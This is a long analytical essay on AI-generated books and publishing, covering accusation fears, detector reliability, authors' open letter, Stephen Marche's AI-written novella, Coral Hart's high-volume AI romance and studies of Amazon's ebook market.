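The thriller writer Andrea Bartz is more worried about what suspicion will do to writers who never use AI. She was a lead plaintiff in the copyright suit that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, settled for $1.5 billion. In a New York Times op-ed published on 25 March, which Currier (2026) excerpts on a copyright blog, she says she is bracing for readers to ask, "Did you actually write this?" Readers still trust themselves to recognize chatbot prose, but she expects the models to improve until readers can't, and she expects readers to doubt every writer after that.

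Bartz developed the argument five days later in her newsletter post *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* She imagines a "Red Scare" in which spiteful writers ruin their rivals with accusations and politicians get unflattering books cancelled before publication. The accused would have few ways to clear themselves. In a note added in April, Bartz said she had no idea what had happened with *Shy Girl*, and that such uncertainty is itself corrosive, because readers who can't be sure a person wrote a book may not bother with it. She has seen shoppers say they are wary of anything published after 2022.

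The best answer to Bartz is that writers can offer proof that their work is their own. After her op-ed, she heard from the founder of Verify My Writing, a service that uses Pangram's technology to check and certify human work. She tried it on a passage of her own and a ChatGPT imitation, and felt some relief when it identified both correctly. But in May the critic Ron Charles had ChatGPT write a short item in his voice, paid the service $10, and received a certificate that it was fully human. Bartz went back to thinking that nobody can be sure unless the author confesses or leaves a prompt in the text. One failure doesn't show how often the service fails, but a certificate that someone can get for a chatbot's work in ninety seconds won't do much to reassure a suspicious reader.

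凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese report of a November Wired article, says Bartz told Wired she had realised almost immediately that *Shy Girl* could set off a witch-hunt, because anyone can accuse anyone and the harm may be done without firm evidence. By then she could also point to an accusation from October, when Vauhini Vara suggested in The Atlantic that AI was probably involved in "The Blue Fighter", a story that won the Caine Prize. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) responded under a subtitle about AI poisoning the well for everyone.

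The argument from honesty can easily turn into the kind of accusation Bartz fears, as a French case shows. On 21 September 2026 Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born poet living in Québec, won the Prix du roman Fnac for a novel about a refugee. Kahl (2026) reports in *The Author Who Never Used AI* that an anonymous account on X announced the same day that it had run passages through Pangram and that a machine had written almost all of the book. The man behind the account, the essayist Samuel Fitoussi, soon came forward. He believed that authors have long had a moral pact with their readers and feared that AI-written books were destroying it. This pact closely resembles the contract in the UnHerd essay. By Kahl's account, though, Orélien finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. If he can show that draft, the accusation that a machine wrote nearly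 everything looks very weak, though a chatbot could still have reworded the text later.

In *Exactly how to resist generative AI*, Bartz argues against doing what Fitoussi did. She says it is wrong to run someone else's words through a detector without their consent, and that nobody has the right to ruin a career over a writer's use of dashes. She accepts that readers may object to an author who has admitted using AI or left a prompt in the published text. She also has a practical concern that bullying teaches people to hide what they do, which makes a "human-made" label meaningless. Her rule would protect innocent writers but also careful cheats. Under it, Spero would not have scanned *Shy Girl*, and Hachette might well have published the American edition.

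Suspicion may also fall unevenly. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, argues that demands for proof arrive when Black writers find success. She also argues that writers are held to different rules from the owners of publishing houses, who can use AI for marketing copy and rejection letters. The second claim is easier to establish because publishers talk openly about using AI. Testing the first would require comparing how often successful Black and white authors are accused on similar evidence.

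### The open letter and the claim that people can choose

The plainest statement that AI-written books are a choice is an open letter from June 2025, nine months before Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*. In the letter, reproduced in Literary Hub's *Against AI*, more than 70 authors, including Lauren Groff, R.F. Kuang and Colleen Hoover, asked the Big Five and every other American publisher to pledge never to release "books that were created by machines". *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (Veltman, 2025) reports that the accompanying petition drew more than 1,100 signatures in under 24 hours.

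The authors set out seven pledges for publishers. Publishers would not publish, openly or secretly, books written with AI tools that "stole" from their authors, or invent authors for those books. They would not use AI built on stolen art in book design, and would hire only human narrators for audiobooks. The other three protect staff. Publishers would not replace employees with AI, create jobs overseeing it, or turn copy-editors into people who correct a machine's copy-editing.

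The authors also wrote that AI is "here to stay", the phrase that irritated Read when Stephen Marche used it. They accepted that the technology may do some good, but denied that replacing artists is part of that good. Their position is consistent, because a publisher can believe that AI will last and still decline to publish novels written by it.

Rioghnach Robinson, a novelist who helped organise the letter, told Veltman that the authors had turned to publishers as the next and possibly the last line of defence because of two copyright rulings that week. Federal judges had ruled for Anthropic and Meta, which suggested that AI companies could lawfully train on books they had obtained legally. Without a pledge, she said, "nothing's stopping publishing houses from AI-generating their authors out of existence." The newsletter AI Humanist later applauded Hachette's cancellation but was similarly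 suspicious, saying that the company's executives would drop authors tomorrow if they thought AI could write $35 bestsellers.

The letter was thus mainly a defence against greedy publishers, but Hachette seems to have been careless rather than greedy when it bought *Shy Girl* from a person who says she wrote it. A publisher could sign all seven pledges in good faith and make the same mistake, because it can refuse an AI-written book only if it recognises it as one. Literary Hub treats the problem as one of labour, in which publishers keep cutting staff and the remaining editors do two or three people's work, with little time to edit. The pledges on jobs might therefore have done more to stop *Shy Girl* than the pledge on books.

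The opening appeal rules out machine-made books altogether, but the pledge covers only those written with tools that stole from the publisher's authors. An AI company that paid for all its training books could say that its novels were allowed. Many signatories would hate that result, which comes from combining two complaints, one about theft and one about machines writing books at all.

The Spectator Australia's columnist wants a stricter system, in which publishers' contracts forbid using AI for "generating, editing or rewriting" any part of a text, and authors who refuse to sign have their books labelled as AI work. The columnist distrusts badges for human-written books because they rely on a chain of people taking each other's word. A contract would at least create consequences for lying. Ballard's book would have broken such a contract even by her own account, since she says her editor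 used AI. But someone would still have to discover the breach, so the contract would mostly deter people who expect to be caught.

The other critics are less confident that people can resist AI writing, or don't argue that they can. Leith tells writers not to use the tools but proposes no wider remedy. The UnHerd essayist predicts a branch of therapy for writers addicted to LLMs. Shriver thinks fear of being found out is stopping people for now. Bartz does believe in resistance, and says using AI less is worthwhile even for those who can't give it up. In *Why I'm against the use of generative AI altogether*, she objects to the companies rather than their users, many of whom she says she loves.

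Courquet-Lesaulnier treats inevitability as a sales pitch. She quotes Keith Riegert, president of Stable Book Group, who said he promotes AI in publishing because "you use AI or you die at this point." A publisher who believes that will buy the tools, and its rivals will feel they have to follow. Fete Worse Than Death's *new writing + a scandal in plain sight* makes the same point about newsrooms, arguing that widespread use of AI isn't inevitable but "thinking so might make it true". Even if Riegert is right about the business, a publisher could use AI for marketing without ever publishing an AI-written novel.

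The most sensible warning against refusing to use AI comes from Tom Rosenstiel, who writes about the future of journalism. He told CJR that if people just say AI is bad and decline to use it, "it will happen to us." The same article contrasts his view with that of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who says technology has no natural progression and that everything depends on who gets the resources to carry out which ideas. Their views overlap, because a journalist who ignores AI leaves those decisions to someone else. The writers who signed the open letter did not ignore it. They told publishers which uses to rule out and said their own future contracts would reflect the same beliefs as far as possible. This gives the best-selling signatories some power, but a first-time novelist very little.

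## Stephen Marche and the writers who accept AI as a tool

Stephen Marche, a Canadian novelist and journalist, agrees with the open letter's signatories that AI is here to stay, but he wants writers to work with it. He argued for this in a Guardian op-ed headlined *I wrote a novel using AI* (2026), published soon after Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*. The rest of the headline says writers "must accept" the technology, though Read is sure Marche didn't choose those words.

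Marche calls AI a "disruptive tool" that will bring neither an apocalypse nor the answer to all of life's problems. He thinks anyone who tries to make art with AI will see that the apparent choice between avoiding it and automating their writing is a "false binary", because there are ways of working in between. He calls avoiding AI, or pretending to, "retrograde and fearful", and says writers who automate their work forget that people make art for other people.

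He also argues that writers will keep their value. Models are good at writing average prose, so he thinks competent but banal work will become worthless. He expects people to adapt, as they have in chess.

His first option lumps together novelists who write every word themselves and novelists who hide their use of a chatbot. Both say they don't use AI, but much of the anger over *Shy Girl* came from people who care about the difference between them.

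### How Marche made *Death of an Author*

The novel in the headline is *Death of an Author*, a murder mystery novella that Pushkin Industries published in 2023 under the name Aidan Marchine. It was 95 percent computer-generated. Marche had been experimenting with computer-generated fiction since at least 2017, when he and a computer scientist built a program to help generate a science fiction story for Wired. Around 2020, he published a horror story that was 17 percent computer-generated.

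Marche described his method to the novelist and podcaster Joanna Penn (2023). He first asked ChatGPT for short blocks of text, specifying the mixture of sentence types, five or six adjectives for the style and the information each paragraph had to contain. He then put the results into Sudowrite, a program for fiction writers, and used its buttons to shorten them, add detail or change the style. He found ChatGPT's prose functional but not beautiful. For striking images he used a model from the Canadian company Cohere, giving it about 15 examples of the kind of line he wanted. He said all the good lines in the book came from Cohere.

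The novella therefore counts as AI-generated, even though Marche decided what each passage should do. He compared himself to a hip-hop producer, who recombines other people's music and needs to know a great deal of it. For his PhD, Marche had to read the major English literature from 900 AD onwards, and this knowledge let him ask for Dickens filtered through Hemingway and recognise a good result.

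Marche told Penn that the process was no easier than ordinary writing, because the effort is intellectual rather than mechanical. His novella is a poor guide to how AI writing spreads, since the Fortune and Substack journalists in Read's essay use AI to save time. Marche thought the world already had too much text and wanted to find out what a model could do that people couldn't. His current project, *Infinite Prayer for Peace* (2026), fits that aim better than a murder mystery did. The work, which the Swedish museum Bildmuseet put online six days before Hachette's cancellation, uses a model trained on the prayers of various religions to display a new prayer for peace every minute.

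In *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (2023), Marche complained that people call AI art garbage and also say it will destroy creativity, apparently without noticing the contradiction. The two claims conflict less than he thinks, because bad books could do a lot of damage if there were enough of them to bury the good ones.

### Where other writers draw the line

Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, agrees with Marche less than he seems to. He wrote *Why Writers Should Use AI More* (Leslie, 2026) in response to the Commonwealth Prize for "The Serpent in the Grove". He noticed that people in technology had recognised the story's style at once while the literary judges had not, and he suspects the judges don't read much chatbot prose. He advises writers to ask an LLM for its own version of a scene from a favourite novel, so that they learn to recognise its style. He tells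 them not to let AI do their writing, because a story that no person wrote "has no purpose". He finds book people hostile to AI in general but lenient about it in prizes, which he thinks is the wrong way around.

Leslie's evidence is thin, since it rests mainly on one keen reader of fiction, Nabeel Qureshi, who raised the alarm on X about the story. But his proposal would take little effort, and it might have helped whoever copy-edited *Shy Girl* at Wildfire.

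The critic Henry Oliver goes further. In *AI and the future of literature*, he debates the subject by email with Sam Kahn, an editor of The Metropolitan Review, which had denounced AI in its manifesto. Oliver mentions using the models o1 and R1, which dates the exchange to early 2025. He treats AI as a "super-Google" and would also use it for proofreading, editorial feedback and new lines of thought. He doesn't mind if one novelist refuses to use AI, but thinks it would be foolish for the whole literary world to refuse.

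Oliver does not name any use of AI that he would forbid. He thinks a lack of experience may be what stops AI from writing great literature at present, but he calls this speculation. In another essay for his newsletter, The Common Reader, he says AI is unlikely to become a traditional novelist or poet and may instead produce a new form of art. He imagines a digital novel that combines writing with video, live search and voices.

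Kahn accepts AI as a subject for fiction and as a research assistant, but he objects when it writes the main body of a text, since the writer then becomes a spectator of his own work. The battle scenes in his novel about Eisenhower took months of technical research. A chatbot could have written them, and he expects many writers to find the temptation overwhelming. He thinks giving in would defeat the purpose, because he was writing the book to find out why Eisenhower mattered to him.

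Kahn and Oliver also disagree about why people read. Kahn wants another person's honest experience of the world, which AI doesn't have. Oliver replies that people read Agatha Christie for her plots, not her experience. That is a good answer for detective stories, and it implies that some kinds of books are much more exposed to AI than others.

Kahn also uses chess, but his comparison supports Marche less. Players can study with computers as much as they like, but tournaments ban computers during live play. Kahn, in *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, adds that being "objectively better" has no value in itself when people do something for pleasure. Chess therefore gives some reason to expect that people will go on writing, and reading each other, even if machines surpass them. But the tournament ban is closer to the refusal Marche calls fearful than to his middle way. A similar ban would also be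 harder to enforce for novelists, because officials can't watch them work as they watch chess players.

The Yale Review held a roundtable on 8 April 2026, just after the scandals, with three writers who know AI well. In *AI and the Future of Writing*, Akhtar, Kehlmann and colleagues agree that AI is important but differ over what to do with it.

Daniel Kehlmann, a German-language novelist, has the longest experience with AI. In 2020 he and an early model took turns writing a story, one sentence each, but after two or three pages the program froze or repeated itself. He published a talk about this as a small book, then asked the publisher to withdraw it because the technology had moved on so fast. He says nobody "should" use AI, but that people who don't will often be at a disadvantage. He won't let it write for him because he likes writing, and he doesn't want to read a novel by an AI, even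 a good one. He worries more that readers will leave novels for artificial friends.

The poet and critic Meghan O'Rourke uses chatbots to write about them and admits that she sometimes finds them useful. She declines to tell others what to do. Her objection concerns the value of the work itself. AI thrilled her at first because she could do so much more, but then it made her feel "a bit ill". She expects a growing division between commercial writing and art made for its own sake.

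Of these writers, the playwright and novelist Ayad Akhtar accepts the most use of AI. His play *McNeal*, about a novelist in the age of chatbots, ends with lines that he spent a long time prompting a bot to write. But he thinks a long narrative depends on understanding what it is like to read something, and that LLMs can't understand this. In April 2023 he read an AI-generated television pilot so compelling that he rang Kehlmann and told him they had "three years left". Both were still working as writers when the roundtable took place almost exactly three years later.

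### Does "here to stay" mean that AI will write books?

Read literally, Marche's phrase means only that people will keep using AI, and the surveys support that. In *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) surveyed 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors for the agency Gotham Ghostwriters. He found that 61 percent of the professionals and 42 percent of the fiction authors used AI at least sometimes. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports lower use, with a third of British novelists using AI, mainly for tasks such as looking things up. Bernoff recruited people through newsletters and writers' associations, so his sample may overrepresent those with strong opinions.

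Having AI write the book is much rarer. Of the fiction authors in Bernoff's survey who used AI, 11 percent published its text without significant editing, or about 13 people out of 291. Most of the others used it to brainstorm, search or find the right word. Marche is right that writers don't have to choose between refusing AI and having it write for them, because many already do neither.

But the middle position is less comfortable than Leslie and Kahn suggest. Among the professionals who used AI, 63 percent had it generate text that they then edited. Some probably kept only a phrase or two, while others may have kept nearly all of it. A writer can start by using AI for research and end up with AI-generated text without ever deciding to automate anything. This makes AI-written books more likely than the phrase "AI as a tool" suggests, but not inevitable, since many of these writers could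 stop at using AI to edit their own sentences.

The word "must" in the headline depends on a different argument, that writers who refuse AI will fail. Oliver says they "will be left behind", and Bernoff says they are at risk of it. Terribleminds (2025), a writer's blog, replies that writers who don't use AI "remain perfectly viable" and that the warning works by frightening people. Bernoff reports that the most advanced users had a median income of $120,100, against $73,400 for nonusers, but the gap more likely reflects who takes up AI, since corporate writers use it more than journalists do. Those who only dabbled earned $101,200, slightly more than regular but basic users, and occasional use can't explain an income $28,000 higher than that of nonusers. Bernoff also left fiction authors out of the comparison.

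### Do models produce only the average?

Marche's claim about the average is plausible when a chatbot gets a one-line request for a novel, but less plausible when the user knows what to ask for, as his own experience shows. Speaking of the models of 2023, he told Penn that some of the images in his novella had a kind of "majesty", and that no living writer could imitate a mode of speech as precisely as ChatGPT.

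By 2026, AI-generated fiction was apparently winning prizes. The Commonwealth story "The Serpent in the Grove" beat 7,806 rivals, according to New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026). Leslie reports that the AI detector Pangram rated it 100 percent AI-generated and also flagged two of that year's other winners. In Peru, El País reported that Pangram had rated David Silva Rojas's award-winning novel *Donde el agua trabaja* 99 percent AI-generated, according to Tipismana Urbano's *The Part About the Machines* (2026). These are detector results, not admissions, and Charman's *Why Olga Tokarczuk Is Wrong About AI* (2026) notes that Jamir Nazir, author of "The Serpent in the Grove," is said to deny using AI for it.

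Marche's argument depends on models being stuck at the average and on readers no longer rewarding average writing. If the detector is right about the Commonwealth story, the story counts against one of these assumptions. If the judges were right to admire it, models can do better than average. Leslie thinks the judges were wrong and that the writing is terrible, full of metaphors that make no sense. In that case, a prize jury preferred banal prose to thousands of other entries, so banal prose can still be rewarded.

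Critics can also make a stronger claim about originality. Adam Kirsch argues in The Atlantic, in a passage Currier quotes, that AI writing "never challenges the way we think or see", even on request. He thinks people can find new ways of using language because, unlike models, they can draw on experiences of reality. Akhtar makes a similar point about experience. Prizes can't settle this because juries often reward conventional work, and blind experiments can test whether readers like a passage more easily than whether it changes how they see. But "never" is a strong claim about a technology that, in six years, went from freezing after three pages to being suspected of writing prize-winning work.

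Marche may be right that a writer can no longer charge much for competent banality, but that doesn't mean publishers will stop selling it. Tap water is cheap because it is easy to supply, and people still drink it. In the Cambridge survey, 66 percent of respondents described romance authors as "extremely threatened" by AI, which makes sense only if they expect readers to go on wanting formulaic books.

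### Does open use answer the complaint?

*Death of an Author* is open with readers about its use of AI. The pseudonym is a joke about machines, the afterword explains the method, and a review in the NZ Herald discussed the book as a product of the chatbot era. Marche told Penn that writers should be "very clear" with publishers about using AI, and shouldn't use it if the publisher objects. If Ballard's editor had followed that rule, Hachette would at least have known about the AI use when it bought the book.

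He was less strict about telling readers. He hoped they would know a writer had used AI and not mind, but he compared AI to a spell-checker, which people forget about, and to computer effects in films, which he said mostly go unnoticed. Someone who thinks a novel is a contract with its author would still want to know about the AI before buying the book.

Other people object to AI writing itself, and being open about using it doesn't satisfy them. On the morning *McNeal* opened in New York in 2024, The Atlantic published an interview in which Akhtar described using AI for the play. He thinks the interview made critics more hostile, though he concedes that the subject had also touched a nerve. The play still broke Lincoln Center's box office record by $500,000.

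The Polish novelist Olga Tokarczuk, who won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Literature, faced a stronger backlash for admitting to less. Notes from Poland's *Polish Nobel literature laureate Tokarczuk sparks controversy after admitting using AI* (2026) quotes her telling a conference in May that she often gives a chatbot an idea and asks, "Darling, how could we develop this beautifully?" She had also asked it which songs her characters might have danced to, and caught a mistake in one of the answers. After the outcry, she said in a statement, reproduced in Lit Hub's *Olga Tokarczuk has responded to the controversy* (2026), that she used AI only for "faster preliminary research" and wrote the novel alone. She added that she is sometimes inspired by dreams, but that they are her own.

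Her statement is narrower than her original remarks, because developing an idea involves more than research. She may have spoken loosely on stage, or she may have learned that candour was a mistake, a lesson other novelists could easily draw too.

In Bernoff's survey, the most advanced AI users were the least keen on labels. Only 25 percent of them wanted writers to label anything produced with AI's help, compared with 91 percent of nonusers. For AI-generated content, the figures were 55 and 97 percent. Marche's openness is a fair answer to the charge of concealment in his own case, but voluntary labeling would depend on the people who have the most to lose by doing it.

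## Whether the book market rewards AI-written books

Marche expects competent but banal prose to become worthless. If Max Read is right about incentives, people will keep producing it wherever a platform pays for volume. For books, the best place to test that is Amazon's self-publishing business. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that Amazon has over two thirds of the global ebook market. Amazon also sells many books that no publisher selected.

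### How Amazon pays authors

An author uploads a manuscript to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, sets a price and keeps a share of each sale, usually 35 or 70 percent for an ebook. Listing the book costs almost nothing, and Amazon prints paper copies only when someone orders them, so a novel that sells thirty copies won't lose money unless the author spent money on it.

Authors can also put an ebook into Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow as many books as they like for a monthly fee. Amazon divides a pool of money among the authors according to how many pages subscribers read. Authors therefore earn more if people keep reading, unlike the advertising-funded websites in Read's essay. An author earns thirty times as much from a subscriber who finishes a 300-page novel as from one who gives up after ten pages. But the author still earns something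 from those ten pages, and the subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unknown author.

Releasing books often also helps readers find them. Amazon's sales rank gives recent sales more weight, so a new title can climb the charts while an old one slips. Coral Hart, the best-known author of AI-generated romance, even says Amazon's algorithm rewards authors who release a book at least once a month. She told The Guardian this in November, in an article that Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) quotes at length. Outsiders can't confirm her claim because Amazon doesn't reveal how it recommends books. But Hart also knows authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters to keep up, which suggests that the pressure to publish quickly is real and doesn't depend on AI.

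### Coral Hart's 370 novels

In February 2026, a woman using the pseudonym "Coral Hart" told The New York Times that she had produced more than 200 romance novels with AI in the past year, sold about 50,000 copies and earned six figures. She lives in Cape Town and had worked in publishing for 14 years before she turned to AI, releasing 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names. During the interview, one of her programs generated a whole novel in about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots that finish a book*. Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* quotes her asking "who's going to win the race?" if she needs a day to generate a book and another writer needs six months to write one.

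By October Hart had reached 371 titles. She explained her method in an interview, The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). She supplies the concept, style, characters and an outline of each chapter, and her system drafts the book. She thinks ChatGPT is good at dialogue, Claude at structure and Grok at sex scenes. AI then edits the draft to fix weak plotting and inconsistencies, such as a character's eyes changing colour. Finally, a human proofreader rewrites some of the text and removes phrases that sound like a chatbot. Models write the drafts, so the books are AI-generated, but Hart contributes more than a one-line prompt, which she says produces "a flaming dumpster fire of trash".

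Hart's figures are hard to reconcile. In October she estimated that she had sold more than a million books in digital, print and audio, and had earned over $1 million in 2026 alone. Three weeks later The Guardian put her earnings since 2025 at "high six figures". The two sums could be compatible if The Guardian meant pounds. The jump in sales is harder to explain, because she would have had to go from about 50,000 copies to a million in under a year without doubling her number of titles. She may have started counting borrowed books or free copies. All these numbers come from Hart, so the February figures, which are the lowest, are the safest to use.

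Counter Craft's *Surf's Up in Slop City* notes that Kindle Unlimited pays for pages in books that nobody finishes, and suggests that Hart may be collecting stray clicks without winning real readers. If Amazon pays half a cent a page and each visitor reads ten pages, she would need two million visitors to earn $100,000, or 10,000 visitors for each of 200 novels. Hart told The Guardian that books people quickly abandon would make no business sense, and this calculation supports her.

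The newsletter has a better point about Hart's other income. Hart told the Times that she had taught more than 1,600 people to produce novels with AI, and she was launching a writing program costing $80 to $250 a month. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* objects that both authors the Times interviewed sell such courses, so they profit from the belief that AI is the future of romance. The courses give Hart a reason to exaggerate her success, and they make her business a poor guide to what a newcomer can earn from novels alone.

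Hart doesn't disclose her use of AI unless a sales platform requires it, and she advises other authors not to disclose theirs unless the law requires it. She says that authors who admit using AI get insults and death threats, and that she has received several death threats herself. Elizabeth Ann West, the other author in the Times article, runs a press that publishes only AI-generated novels and discloses this on their Amazon pages. But she also described a commercial reason to hide it, telling the newspaper that AI romance "sells just fine" if the author doesn't reveal the AI.

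### The histories of Blake Whiting

The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?* shows something like Hart's romance trade in popular history. Romance may therefore not be a special case, even though its readers often want another book like the last one. In one week in autumn 2025, 13 books on archaeology and ancient history appeared on Amazon under the name Blake Whiting, at $7.99 for the Kindle edition and $28.99 in hardback. Whiting has no biography, website or university post. The journalist Andrew Lawler investigated and concluded that Whiting doesn't exist and that someone unknown had made the books with AI.

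Lawler recognised his own magazine features in the Whiting books, rearranged and mixed with other material. One of the books, *1177 BC Revisited*, covers the same ground as a well-known book by the archaeologist Eric Cline. Cline found that *1177 BC Revisited* had no footnotes or bibliography and called it "a complete rip off", but conceded that it "reads beautifully and is accurate". Readers praised another of the books for its clear chapters and solid archaeology.

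Amazon says it limits an author to ten titles a week, so the 13 should have attracted attention. A spokeswoman told Lawler that the company removes books that break its guidelines, but declined to comment on Whiting's. Lawler gives no sales figures, and a few happy reviews don't establish whether the scheme made money. But it didn't need to sell many copies, because whoever produced the Whiting books only had to repackage research that had taken Cline and the excavators years. Lawler fears that publishers won't want a second book on the same discovery, in which case a cheap repackaging could prevent the researchers' own book from being written.

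### How common such books are

Bowker, the U.S. agency that registers ISBNs (the numbers that identify books in the trade), counted more than 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025. That was 38.7 percent more than in 2024 and about 84 percent of all registered titles, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). An ISBN doesn't show whether AI wrote a book, and many self-published ebooks never get one. In an earlier Bowker series that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, the number of new books fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, while releases on Amazon were climbing.

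The economists Reimers and Waldfogel counted Amazon releases and found that new English-language ebooks rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026) reports that Amazon disputes this growth but won't share its own figures. The economists also used Pangram to check 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books released between 2020 and 2025 for AI text. The share with AI text was close to zero until 2022, then climbed to 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and over 60 percent during 2025. This fits the release figures, because if people had kept releasing 100,000 books a month without AI, the other 200,000 would make up two thirds of the total.

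A preview shows only the beginning of a book, however, so the count could include a book that is human-written except for its introduction, and it would miss AI-written text that appears only in later chapters. The 60 percent figure also covers every category, and nonfiction accounts for much of the growth. Monthly releases of travel books, for example, rose ninefold.

Chakrabarty and colleagues instead scanned the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-written in 20 percent of the novels, and a smaller share in another 17 percent. The Guardian described the first figure as a fifth of recently self-published books, but the sample contains only genre fiction and leaves out titles that never ranked better than 1.5 million in Amazon's sales ranking. Those exclusions probably explain much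 of the gap between 20 and 60 percent, since the sample leaves out AI books that hardly anyone bought.

A novel with a quarter of its text flagged may still be mostly the author's own wording. The share of novels with more than half their text flagged, 15 percent, is a better measure of how many are AI-generated. That figure still depends on the detector, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text.

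Surveys of authors cover more than AI-written books. BookBub, a company that promotes ebooks, surveyed 1,229 authors in April 2025, most of them exclusively self-published. Reimers and Waldfogel report that 45 percent used AI to assist with their work, while 48 percent neither used it nor planned to. An author who asks ChatGPT for a subtitle counts as a user, so the 45 percent doesn't show how many books are AI-written. The University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists is more useful on AI's effects. In it, 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income, partly through the loss of other work that supports their novels, and 85 percent expected it to reduce their income in future. These are the novelists' own impressions, and people worried about AI may blame it for a bad year.

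*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell et al., 2025) examined 186,000 US newspaper articles and flagged about 9 percent as partly or wholly AI-generated. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found about the same share in early 2026 in the largest group of web pages it sampled. Read built his argument on online media, but self-published books seem to have adopted AI text faster. One likely reason is that newspapers have editors and reputations to protect, while anyone can open a Kindle account.

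### Many titles, fewer readers

Most AI books on Amazon attract very few readers. In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, the average book with AI text had 5.9 reader ratings, against 81.9 for a human one. Some of that gap exists because AI books are newer, but they still had 61 percent fewer ratings after the economists adjusted for age, category and month of release. Low demand doesn't always stop people from making more. According to Kaspersky's *Into the rabbit hole*, a retired security consultant called Bill Johns sold only a couple of copies of his first ChatGPT book and generated another 444 within a year. Financial incentives hardly explain his output, but people will also publish for fun when a book costs almost nothing to make.

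The novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study did better, as expected in a sample without the worst sellers. The 20 percent with substantial AI text made 12.1 percent of sales in the period up to 90 days after release. Among the best-selling 5 percent of novels, their share was 10 percent. These results suggest that the market does reward some of these books. Their share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. One sold 80,431 copies in a year, and readers spent $643,000 on it.

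The study also argues that AI books dilute the market, with so many new titles competing for readers' money that each earns less. Its most dramatic figure is the catalogue's 38-fold growth in three years, while quarterly revenue grew ninefold. The 38-fold figure is partly a result of the counting method, which starts with the books released in the first quarter of 2023 and adds every later release. Counted this way, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold even if authors had published at a steady rate.

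A better test compares what books released in different years earned over the same period after launch. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. Among novels with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI titles don't fully explain the decline. For these novels, it rose by 35 percent in the eighth genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI arrived last and had the smallest presence. Human-written books also had a smaller lead over AI books in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, where all books compete for the same subscribers. These are correlations, and a genre's popularity can change for many reasons, but dilution is a plausible explanation.

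Reimers and Waldfogel are more optimistic. They found that ratings for human-written books held steady, and their latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), reports that authors active before LLMs have released more books without cutting their non-AI output. Both studies can be right, because an author can publish as much as ever, get as many ratings per book, and still earn less from each. If that is happening, it strengthens Read's case, since a writer who earns less per book has another reason to write the next one faster.

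### A worked example

Many poorly selling books can still pay when each takes little time and money to produce. Suppose an AI author and a conventional author each work 1,600 hours a year and receive $2.50 per copy after Amazon's cut. The AI author sells 50,000 copies across 200 novels, based on Hart's February figures. The other numbers are assumptions. The AI author spends eight hours and $200 on each book, mainly for a cover and a light proofread. The conventional author spends 400 hours and $2,000 on each book and sells 3,000 copies of it.

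| | High-volume AI author | Conventional author |
|---|---|---|
| Titles a year | 200 | 4 |
| Copies sold per title | 250 | 3,000 |
| Income per title | $625 | $7,500 |
| Cash cost per title | $200 | $2,000 |
| Profit per title | $425 | $5,500 |
| Profit a year | $85,000 | $22,000 |

The AI author makes nearly four times as much money as the conventional author, even though each of the conventional author's novels sells twelve times as many copies. To match that income, the conventional author would have to sell about 9,300 copies of each book or write faster. The conventional author would make $66,000 by writing 12 books a year, Hart's old pace, if sales and costs per title stayed the same.

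The AI author's profit is fragile, though, because it disappears if sales fall from 250 copies to 80. Anyone can copy her method, and Hart teaches it. If Hart's 1,600 students each published 200 novels a year, they would add 320,000 titles, about as many as Amazon gained in one month in late 2025. Few will publish anywhere near that many, but early profits in this business attract competitors who then wipe them out. Large numbers of AI-written books could keep appearing even then, because an author who skips the proofreader and makes a cover for $5 comes out ahead after selling three copies, if she doesn't count her time.

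Authors who publish fewer books than Hart face a milder version of the same choice. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author and found that those with AI text released in 2023 drew about 35 percent fewer ratings, a gap that shrank over the next two years. If ratings track sales, an author in 2023 would still have sold more copies in total by using AI, as long as it let her publish at least 1.6 times as many books. That increase is far smaller than Hart's pace requires, and it might tempt many novelists who would never release 200 books a year.

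### What trade publishers pay for

Trade publishing weakens this incentive because the publisher has to spend money on every title. A chatbot can save the author months, but the publisher still pays for the advance, editing, printing and promotion, so two hundred novels that sold 250 copies each would ruin it. It can also publish only so many books, so it wants each one to sell well. The literary agents who supply publishers judge manuscripts by their chances of commercial or literary success, as New Statesman (2026) describes.

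AI has also had the least effect among the most popular books. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the surge in new releases had not improved the 200 most-rated titles in a typical category and month, but had improved the selection of lower-ranked ones. Trade publishers mostly compete for the kind of book that ends up near the top.

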